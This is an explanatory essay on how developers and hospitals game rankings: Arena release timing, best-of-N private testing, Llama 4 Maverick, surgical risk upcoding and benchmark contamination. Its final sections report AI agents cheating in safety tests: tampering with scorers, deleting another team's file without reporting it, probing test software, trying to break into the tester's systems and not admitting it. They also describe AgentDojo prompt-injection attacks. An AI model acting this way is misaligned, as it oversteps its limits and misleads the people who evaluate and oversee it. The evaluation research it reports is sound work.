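An AI model's release date can affect its rank without affecting its score. A model ranks first only if nobody has yet released a better one. A developer with a strong model may want to release it before a competitor releases one, or hold it back until a competitor takes the lead.

First place on the Arena changed three times in eight days in November 2024. On November 14, an experimental version of Google's Gemini moved into a tie for first. On November 20, OpenAI took the lead with a new version of GPT-4o. The next day, Google released another experimental Gemini, which tied with OpenAI's model for first.

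Google could not have trained a new model and collected enough votes to rank it in a single day, so it almost certainly had the second Gemini ready, or nearly ready, before OpenAI's release. Developers could also test models on the Arena under anonymous labels, which let a company see a preliminary score before deciding when to publish. Google could therefore time its release, and it had a reason to do so because first place brings publicity.

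The dates alone do not prove that Google timed its release in response to OpenAI's. Both companies were updating their models often, and companies that release something every week or two will sometimes do so on consecutive days by chance. Google may also have set its date before it knew about OpenAI's. Internal plans could settle the question, for example by showing that Google brought its release forward on November 20.

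## Testing many versions and publishing the best

An AI developer that tests a model privately can choose which version to release as well as when. Near the end of development, it usually has several candidates, trained on slightly different data or with different settings. In best-of-N submission, the developer has N of these candidates scored and publishes only the highest score. That score will tend to be too high, even if every test was fair.

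### What luck adds

Suppose a developer has two equally good variants, and the random error in each one's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, but the gap always raises the higher score. With normally distributed errors, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, or 5.6 points.

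Testing more variants gives the developer more chances of a large error in its favor. One variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. Repeating this calculation for every possible score gives the expected gain.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain in standard deviations | Gain if the error is 10 points |
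|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

A new model's score on the Arena can realistically be off by 10 points. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) put the standard deviation of this error at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the models are evenly matched. That is 11 points at the Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and 6.3 points at 3,000. A model that gained 20 points by luck would appear to win 53% of votes against an equal rival. This small advantage can be enough to pass several competitors.

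Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used actual Arena votes to estimate the gain. In a sample of 4,676 matches, where the typical model had 163 votes, the expected gain from testing 27 variants was 45 points. When Messing projected the result to 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, the gain fell to 10 points, compared with about 12 from the formula by Singh and colleagues.

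Luck adds less when the variants' errors are similar, and variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong on a benchmark with fixed questions. If their errors have a correlation of r, the gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.7, testing 27 variants would add 11 points instead of 20. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants could require the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones.

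The Arena lacks this protection because different people vote on each variant. Yang and Chen compared five pairs of models from the same developers in public Arena data and found that the models' errors were nearly independent. Testing many variants there should therefore produce almost the full gain shown in the table.

### When some variants are better

Real variants differ in quality, so the developer also gains by finding a better one. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). On average, a fraction e² ÷ (s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average variant is luck, and the rest is a real difference in quality. The table shows the result for 27 variants when e is 10 points.

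| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants differ, the more the developer gains from testing them all, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. Only the part that comes from luck is a concern for someone choosing a model to use. In the last row, the released model really is 36 points better than the average variant at winning votes, but its published score is 9 points too high.

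Even when a higher score reflects a better model, it can mislead someone who wants to know which developer builds better models. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers. The stronger developer had better variants on average but could enter only one of them. The weaker developer tested several, published the best and ranked higher. The ranking might be right about the two released models, but it would partly reflect how many variants each developer could test.

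### Private tests on the Arena

Singh and colleagues investigated how often developers test variants privately. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than competitors' models.

The researchers assembled records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. But they could not use these records to detect private tests, because the Arena appears to remove votes on private models before it releases data. Their evidence of private testing comes from 5,864 matches they collected between January and March 2025, using a program that visited the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

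The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

These counts depend on models naming their developers correctly, which they do not always do. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves only once each. The researchers could not identify 14 of the private models they found, and they may have missed some variants. The exact number is uncertain, but Meta clearly tested many variants, and the Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

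It is less certain how Meta used the results. Messing and *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of AI contest, both say that Meta published the variant with the best score. That is plausible, but Singh and colleagues could not check it because they had no access to the private scores. Some of the 27 variants may also have been candidates for different models in the Llama 4 family. The study shows that Meta could have chosen a lucky score, but not how much Meta gained.

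### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered versions of Cohere's models in the Arena to see what a developer could gain. They first submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

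The Arena correctly objected that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping error ranges, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. The ranges were roughly 21 points in either direction. If they are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

But this does not answer the researchers' main point, because a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. A developer that published 1069 would score 8.5 points above the average of the two tests, close to the gain of about 6 points expected from two tests with this much error.

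The Arena also said there was no evidence that the copies would rank differently. Its official ranks account for error ranges, so models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank. A 17-point difference could therefore move a model past four others by score without changing its official rank, though the higher score would still look better in an announcement.

The two variants of the larger model probably differed in quality, since chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points only about 3% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues call these scores the "extreme ends" of those the variants obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller. One pair is also weak evidence of how much other developers' variants differ.

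### Whether the gain is 11 points or 100

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing up to 50 variants, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the results inconsistently. In its summary of findings, ten variants add about 100 points, while in the main text and an appendix, twenty add about 50. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score. Neither figure appears in the abstract for the paper's later publication at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, or in the slides by Singh and colleagues.

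The 100-point figure had already spread by then. The Decoder reported that submitting ten variants could raise a model's score by about 100 points even if they barely differed. That is not possible with a normal number of votes. For ten variants to add 100 points, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, and two of them would typically be 73 points apart. For twenty variants to add 50 points, two would typically be about 30 points apart, which is much more believable because Cohere's two variants were 38 points apart.

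The Arena replied that the simulation was arbitrary. The researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve centered on 1200 and chosen its width themselves, and the width determined the result. The criticism is fair, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. The simulation shows how best-of-N submission works, but not how much any developer gained from it.

The Arena estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would add 17.7 points. Their formula is an approximation that runs high for numbers this small. An exact calculation gives about 14, only a few points above the Arena's estimate.

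Singh and colleagues and the Arena disagree more about what happens when variants differ. In the same appendix, Singh and colleagues assume that true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and calculate a gain of about 56 points from 50 variants. They call this selection bias and point out that it would remain even with unlimited votes, but that is because the chosen variant really is better at winning votes. The exact gain is 47 points, of which about 43 come from real differences and 4 come from luck. The Arena is right that a gain this large must come mostly from real differences between models, and that helping developers find their best variant is a legitimate use of a leaderboard.

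### How quickly the luck fades

The Arena also argued that the boost from luck soon disappears because people keep voting after a model's release. New voters know nothing about the private tests, so their votes are not biased toward the lucky variant. If the Arena combines old and new votes, the boost shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A model rated 20 points too high after 1,000 private votes would be about 10 points too high after 1,000 new votes and 5 points too high after 3,000.

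This reduces the harm to people who look at the leaderboard a few months later. It does less for people who read the announcement at launch, when luck affects the score most and the score gets the most attention. If a newer model replaces this one within weeks, this one may never get enough new votes to fully correct its score.

### Who could test variants

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. The Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies submitted more because they develop more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

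The nine tests show that the Arena did not exclude Cohere. But Cohere had never tested private variants before this study, and Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only by asking the Arena about other matters in late 2024. In its reply, the Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. The evidence supports the claim that some developers used private testing more than others, and probably that some were more aware of it, but it does not show that the Arena refused to let smaller developers use it.

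Private tests also give developers more of the visitors' requests, which they can use to train models for the Arena. Cohere's share of these requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A high score is useful to customers only if they can get the model that received it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model ranked near the top of the Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the Maverick model that people could download.

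After users complained, the Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison 2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's matches for the public to examine and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to The Decoder, that version scored much worse.

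Meta had tuned the ranked version of Maverick to appeal to voters, so its advantage on the Arena was probably real rather than mostly luck, and collecting more votes would have confirmed it. The score would have misled customers even if each private variant had been tested fairly, because people who downloaded Maverick got a model without that tuning.

### What the Arena changed

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an Arena policy dated April 30, now requires developers that want a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical. They must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, and must keep it available to the Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

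These rules directly address the Maverick problem. The policy does much less to stop developers from choosing among private variants, as a comparison with Singh and colleagues' recommendations shows.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently | The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing |
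| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer | No limit except the Arena's capacity |
| Have developers disclose how many variants they tested | No such requirement |
| Show voters the models whose scores are most uncertain | Roughly equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |
| List all models removed from voting | A public list of retired models |

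The Arena adopted one safeguard against lucky scores. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. In its 2025 reply, the Arena said it planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every model tested this way but does not specify how many new votes are enough. The Arena's more recent policy keeps the label and still lets developers test multiple variants.

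A label warns readers that a score may change, but it does not correct the score or tell them how many variants the developer tested. Without that number, they cannot judge how much luck to allow for. Yang and Chen give an example from public Arena data on 52 models, in which the first-place model led the second by 2.47 standard errors. By the usual test, a lead of more than 1.64 is unlikely to be luck. If the developer had picked the leader from 27 equally good variants, the lead would need to be about 2.7. The same lead is convincing if the developer tested one variant and inconclusive if it tested 27. (Both models in this example came from the same developer.)

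Many differences on leaderboards are too small to mean much, even when developers test only one version of a model. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance.

### Other ways to remove the luck

Limiting the number of variants would help, since luck adds only 8.5 points with three variants, compared with 20 points with 27. But a developer limited to testing three at once could test three more the next month. Singh and colleagues therefore also suggest a limit for each model launch. A drawback is that developers would have fewer chances to find a variant that people really prefer.

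Publishing every score would let developers keep testing many versions. The highest score would still be too high on average, but readers could see how many others it beat. If the scores of 27 variants differed no more than random error would explain, readers could conclude that the winner was mostly lucky. Developers may resist because this would reveal something about unreleased products. Disclosing only the number of variants would reveal less, although Yang and Chen note that a leaderboard would also need a record of how the developer chose them.

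The Arena could remove the effect of luck without limiting private tests by calculating the public score only from votes cast after release. The private votes would only help the developer choose which variant to release. That variant would then keep its lead from the private round only if it was really better than the others. However, the developer would have no score to announce on launch day.

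*LLM Olympiad* proposes a stricter version of the same idea for tests with fixed tasks. Developers would submit a final version before anyone outside the organizing group had seen the tasks. The organizers would run every model under the same conditions, then publish the tasks. Developers could still compare variants on their own tests, but they could not choose one because it happened to score well on the official tasks.

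On a leaderboard that uses AI models as judges instead of people, collecting more votes reduces only part of the error. The rest comes from which model does the judging and how its instructions are worded. Messing estimated that, at 3,464 matches per model, a developer that could take advantage of both kinds of error would gain 41 points from 27 tries with one judge and one set of instructions. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the gain to 7 points, slightly less than the 10 points for human votes.

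## Raising the score without doing better work

A developer limited to one variant can still raise its score by training that variant for the test. Similarly, surgeons who accept every patient can lower their published death rates by recording those patients as sicker. Neither method requires better work, but some of what looks like manipulation may be better record-keeping or useful training.

### Recording more illness

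New York compares how many of a surgeon's patients die with the number its formula predicts, so each extra illness on a patient's form raises the predicted number and makes the surgeon look better. The surgeon in the earlier example had 200 operations and 4.4 expected deaths, in a state where 2.2% of patients die. If five of the surgeon's patients die, the risk-adjusted rate is 5 ÷ 4.4 × 2.2%, or 2.5%, which is worse than the statewide rate.

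Suppose the hospital now goes back through the charts and adds chronic lung disease to the forms of 40 patients, and the formula raises each one's predicted risk from 2% to 4%. That adds 0.8 expected deaths, for a total of 5.2. The surgeon's rate becomes 5 ÷ 5.2 × 2.2%, or 2.1%, which is below the statewide rate of 2.2%, although the same five patients died.

If the 40 patients really had lung disease, the first figure was unfair to the surgeon and the second is correct. Hospitals therefore have both an honest and a dishonest reason to fill in forms more fully. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* (2012) suggests that teaching doctors to document conditions that raise the risk of death may be important for a hospital's revenue and reputation.

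A wrong entry can even make a complication improve a surgeon's score. If a patient's kidneys fail after an operation and the hospital records kidney failure as an earlier illness, the formula treats the patient as high-risk before surgery. *Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery* found such errors in the insurance claims of 13,577 New York bypass patients from 1991 and 1992. The errors made the statistical model look more accurate than it was. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 78% of cases, but in only 71–73% once the miscoded complications were removed. New York's report cards use a clinical form instead of claims, which should make this error less common.

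### The rise in New York's recorded risks

Green and Wintfeld's *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) found that New York's bypass patients seemed to become much sicker in the first two years of the state's program. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues give the figures in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (2017).

| Condition on the patient's form | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
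| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain at rest or getting worse) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Reported kidney failure among bypass patients rose sevenfold in two years, but the true rate is unlikely to have risen that much. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals had exaggerated how sick their patients were to raise the number of deaths expected among them.

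Hannan and colleagues found that the raw death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%. The risk-adjusted rate fell further because the expected death rate rose by about a third. If patients had not actually become sicker, the true improvement would have been 21%, so changes in recording could explain up to about half of the 41%.

The increases in the table are large enough to produce most of that effect. If each condition doubled a patient's predicted risk and the conditions occurred independently, the increases would raise expected deaths by about 30%. Doubling is a rough assumption, and some of the increase in illness was probably real.

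Chassin and colleagues, who had helped run the program, instead attributed most of the increase to changes in the definitions of the risk factors and to hospitals' having recorded too few illnesses in 1989, which the state found and corrected, according to Shahian and colleagues. The recorded rates then stabilized, which fits this explanation, but exaggeration could also have leveled off once auditors began to look for it.

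Their explanation is a better defense of the hospitals' honesty than of the 41% figure. If the 1989 forms left out many illnesses, the formula predicted too few deaths that year, which made the adjusted death rate too high. The later improvement would then be overstated even if every hospital was honest. Peterson and colleagues' comparison of New York with the rest of the country avoids this problem because it used unadjusted Medicare deaths, which do not depend on the forms.

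Exaggerated illness could also explain another reassuring finding. In the program's first four years, New York hospitals with the highest expected death rates often had the lowest risk-adjusted rates. In a later national study of 494,955 bypass patients, the fifth of hospitals with the highest expected risk had 20% fewer deaths than predicted. Shahian and colleagues take such results as evidence that surgeons who accept very ill patients have little to fear from the formula. But exaggerating patients' illnesses would also raise a hospital's expected death rate and lower its adjusted rate, and only the patients' charts can show whether that happened.

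British hospitals have been suspected of something similar. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* describes a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths recorded under palliative care, and treats it as an abuse of the hospitals' performance figures. Palliative care may also have become more widely available in those years, and the share of deaths alone cannot rule this out.

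### What auditors find

Shahian and colleagues report that New York's audits found exaggerated risk factors and cases in which hospitals had left out patients who died. An auditor who reads only the submitted forms would not notice a missing patient, so auditors also need to compare a hospital's list of cases with its operating room logs, and its reported deaths with government records.

Massachusetts went further and had surgeons and data managers from all 14 of its heart surgery programs review each other's charts, concentrating on the entries that raise predicted risk the most, such as shock or an emergency operation. *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019) reports that they checked about 446 risk entries a year and changed about 83, or nearly one in five. National audits of the same database, which cover a broader range of entries,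 find 95–97% agreement with the charts. A hospital's data can therefore be accurate overall even when many of the entries that most affect predicted risk are wrong.

The reviewers also checked operations that hospitals recorded as a bypass combined with another procedure. The state did not publish results for combined operations, so recording an ordinary bypass as one would remove the patient from the hospital's score. From 2007 to 2014, hospitals submitted about 122 of these a year, and each year reviewers reclassified 33% to 65% of them as ordinary bypasses.

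The share of bypass patients recorded as being in shock suggests how hospitals responded to the reviews.

| Year | Massachusetts, as submitted to the national database | Massachusetts, after review | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 2006 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 2008 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 2010 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 2012 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 2014 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

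At first, reviewers rejected about half of the shock entries. By 2012, the submitted and reviewed figures were nearly equal, so hospitals had apparently learned to apply the definition strictly. But the reviewed figure also fell, so some of the drop in the submitted figure may have come from surgeons turning away patients in shock.

The early errors may have been honest. In 2004, Massachusetts hospitals recorded shock only slightly more often than hospitals elsewhere, most of which were in states that did not publish surgeons' results. Hospitals everywhere may have used a loose definition of shock, which only Massachusetts corrected.

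Some entries can improve a score so much that auditors need to check every one. Massachusetts let cardiologists mark an artery-opening procedure as "compassionate use" if the patient was in a coma, needed a machine to support circulation or was already receiving CPR. About 70% of these patients died, compared with 4.5% of other patients who were in shock or having the most serious type of heart attack. A false entry for one of those other patients could add about half an expected death, the same as 85 planned procedures with a risk of 0.6% each. In 2009, experts accepted 91 of the 128 compassionate-use entries, or 71%, according to Shahian and colleagues.

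The state also let hospitals ask to exclude patients with exceptional risks that the formula did not cover. Experts accepted only 7 of 26 such requests in 2009, and 18% in 2014. If a rejected request only means that the patient counts as usual, a hospital loses nothing by asking. A small penalty for unjustified requests could discourage them, but it might also make doctors less willing to treat patients who may or may not qualify for exclusion.

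Checking every chart is expensive, so auditors usually take samples. Hospitals could then take care only with the items they expect auditors to check. New York's program for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, therefore changes the list of audited items. According to IPRO's *data audit process and purpose*, the choice of items depends partly on earlier audit results and on how much an item affects the death rate, and auditors generally cover every item at least once a year.

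### Training on the Arena's requests

AI developers can train their models on material similar to a test's, though they cannot change how difficult the test looks. Such training is possible even for the Arena, where visitors write their own requests, because people often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the 197,217 requests the Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

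A developer with last month's requests can therefore prepare for some of next month's. Large developers have the most requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request the model gets, but a developer whose model is hosted by another company may have to ask for a 20% sample.

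To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests collected from the Arena. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

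| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. By the Arena's rating formula, the full increase is worth about 200 points against the same opponent. The researchers had not tried to find the best mixture, so a developer that did might gain more.

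The Arena objected that the experiment does not measure performance on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings of models have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general. A model trained specifically on Arena data could gain more on ArenaHard than with human voters, so the 200 points are not a reliable forecast of an Arena score.

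The comparison with 0% Arena data also exaggerates the advantage of having more data than others, since any developer can use the many conversations the Arena has published. Comparing a developer that has some Arena data with one that has a lot is more relevant, and the gain from 30% to 70% was only 7 percentage points. Even this comparison is an imperfect guide, because the experiment changed the proportion of Arena data within a fixed amount of training.

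Singh and colleagues suggest that the gains may be overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of skills that carry over to other tasks. The flat MMLU scores show that the gains did not extend to academic questions. But MMLU doesn't test whether a model gives helpful answers to open-ended requests, and training on real requests could reasonably improve that. A better check would have people compare the three copies on requests from outside the Arena, such as those from a company's customers.

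These other requests may be quite different from those on Arena. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also cut off requests at 12,000 characters, so it could not test work on long documents.

### Answers that please voters

A developer can also train a model to write in a style that voters like, as Meta did with the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The Arena had already found in 2024 that voters tended to prefer longer answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with more headings, lists and bold text. It responded with a method called style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the formula that predicts which one will win. The Arena can then estimate how much of a model's success comes from style and remove that part from the model's rating.

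When the Arena first applied this method, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding, but it can also remove some deserved credit when an answer is longer because it covers something the other missed. And a model can still win votes through flattery or a cheerful tone, which a count of words and headings does not measure.

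### Leaked questions

Benchmarks with fixed questions have a simpler problem. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. (It differs from cheating during a test, for example by looking up the answer.)

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real bugs in public software, is a prominent example. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. Models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's bugs, but at most 53% on bugs from software outside the benchmark. Since the models could not see the code, they must have relied partly on memory. Some of that memory may be ordinary familiarity with popular software, which also helps programmers.

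In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory, so some models were getting credit for remembering answers. It had also examined 138 problems that its models often failed, and judged that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Researchers can measure contamination more directly by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioning new math problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and scores tended to fall further for models that were better at reproducing the old ones. But the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

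*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on math competition problems as soon as the problems became public. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high school competition. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not account for the models' ability to do mathematics, because the best models also did well on new problems from harder competitions, which they could not have memorized.

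### Why Kaggle contests held up

Contestants can also use their scores to learn about the hidden answers. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits random answers 100 times. About half of these entries will score above 50% by luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the entries that scored below 50%, then uses the most common answer to each question across all 100 entries. This combined entry would score about 60%, but it would still score about 50% on new questions.

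Larger tests make this harder. With 10,000 questions, the same trick yields only about 53%. Kaggle contests also limit feedback. While a contest is running, contestants usually see scores on only part of the test data and can submit only a few entries a day. The final ranking uses the rest of the data, so an entry that has merely adapted to the first part loses its advantage.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests. If contestants had adapted heavily to the public scores, their final scores should have been much worse. The paper found little evidence of this, even though many contestants had submitted entries repeatedly. Most were apparently using the feedback to find methods that worked in general.

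This is good evidence that not every popular benchmark is worthless, but it applies less well to language models. Kaggle contestants did not have the answers to the test questions, whereas a language model may have been trained on them, even if its developer makes few submissions. The hidden final test may also have changed contestants' behavior, since they knew that adapting to the public scores would not win the prize. On a benchmark with no final test, a developer can keep any gain from doing so.

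### Keeping the test secret and new

Hidden questions protect a benchmark as long as they stay hidden. They also let organizers check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on published and hidden questions, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience. A model that had memorized the published questions would score higher on those.

But organizers cannot always keep questions secret from the developer. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the organizers have to send the questions there. The developer could save the questions and train its next model on them, unless a contract forbids it and the developer complies. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified.

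New questions reduce the need for secrecy. ForecastBench uses questions about future events, and *MathArena* uses new problems from annual competitions. But the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a higher score this year does not necessarily mean a better model. Organizers can measure the change in difficulty by testing older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

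Organizers can also give developers less information about their results. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that shows a contestant a new score only when it beats their previous best by a clear margin. The contestant with random answers would then learn almost nothing from most entries. Developers trying to improve their models would also learn less, because they could not see whether a small change had helped.

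## Publishing safety scores for AI models

Most AI leaderboards measure how well models do something useful. A safety score measures how often a model does something unsafe or forbidden in tests, so a lower score is better. Most public safety data still come from developers' tests of their own models, but outside organizations now publish scores too. These scores give developers a reason to make their models safer and to make them look safer.

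### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work, and ranks 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

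The score is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A score of 20% could mean that a model always cheats in five scenarios and never in the rest, or that it cheats one time in five in all of them. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios.

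Gray Swan writes the tests and runs them on new releases, so Gray Swan, not the developers, chooses the models and settings. It says it publishes every result, and it keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It has not run every test on every model, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads, with scores of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

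Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, says they should have no other significant business with those companies. The tracker is a different kind of evaluation, but the same concern applies because a tester may hesitate to embarrass a customer. Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its results show no obvious favoritism, at least toward Google, whose models came first on one test and last on another.

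### Cheating in the British institute's tests

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has them find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. In July 2026, news outlets covered AISI's study of how often models broke the rules of these tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study cheated.

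AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the exercise and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

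More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concludes that training methods matter a good deal, not just capability. If so, a developer can lower its cheating score by training its models better, although five models are too few to say much about trends.

AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums. Missed cases would make a ranking less reliable, because a model that cheats in ways the monitor misses would look more honest than one that cheats openly. Asking the models does not solve this, because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They also described it as wrong less than half the time.

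### An established test in a new setting

AgentDojo, an established benchmark, tests whether AI agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might read a message that tells it to forward a security code to a stranger. The AI company Reflection used the benchmark to compare its new model, Beam, with ten others (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It ran the models in its own agent software, with the tasks and standard attack from AgentDojo version 1.2.2. Each model faced 949 attacks. The table gives the results for five of the models.

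| Model | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with a safety instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
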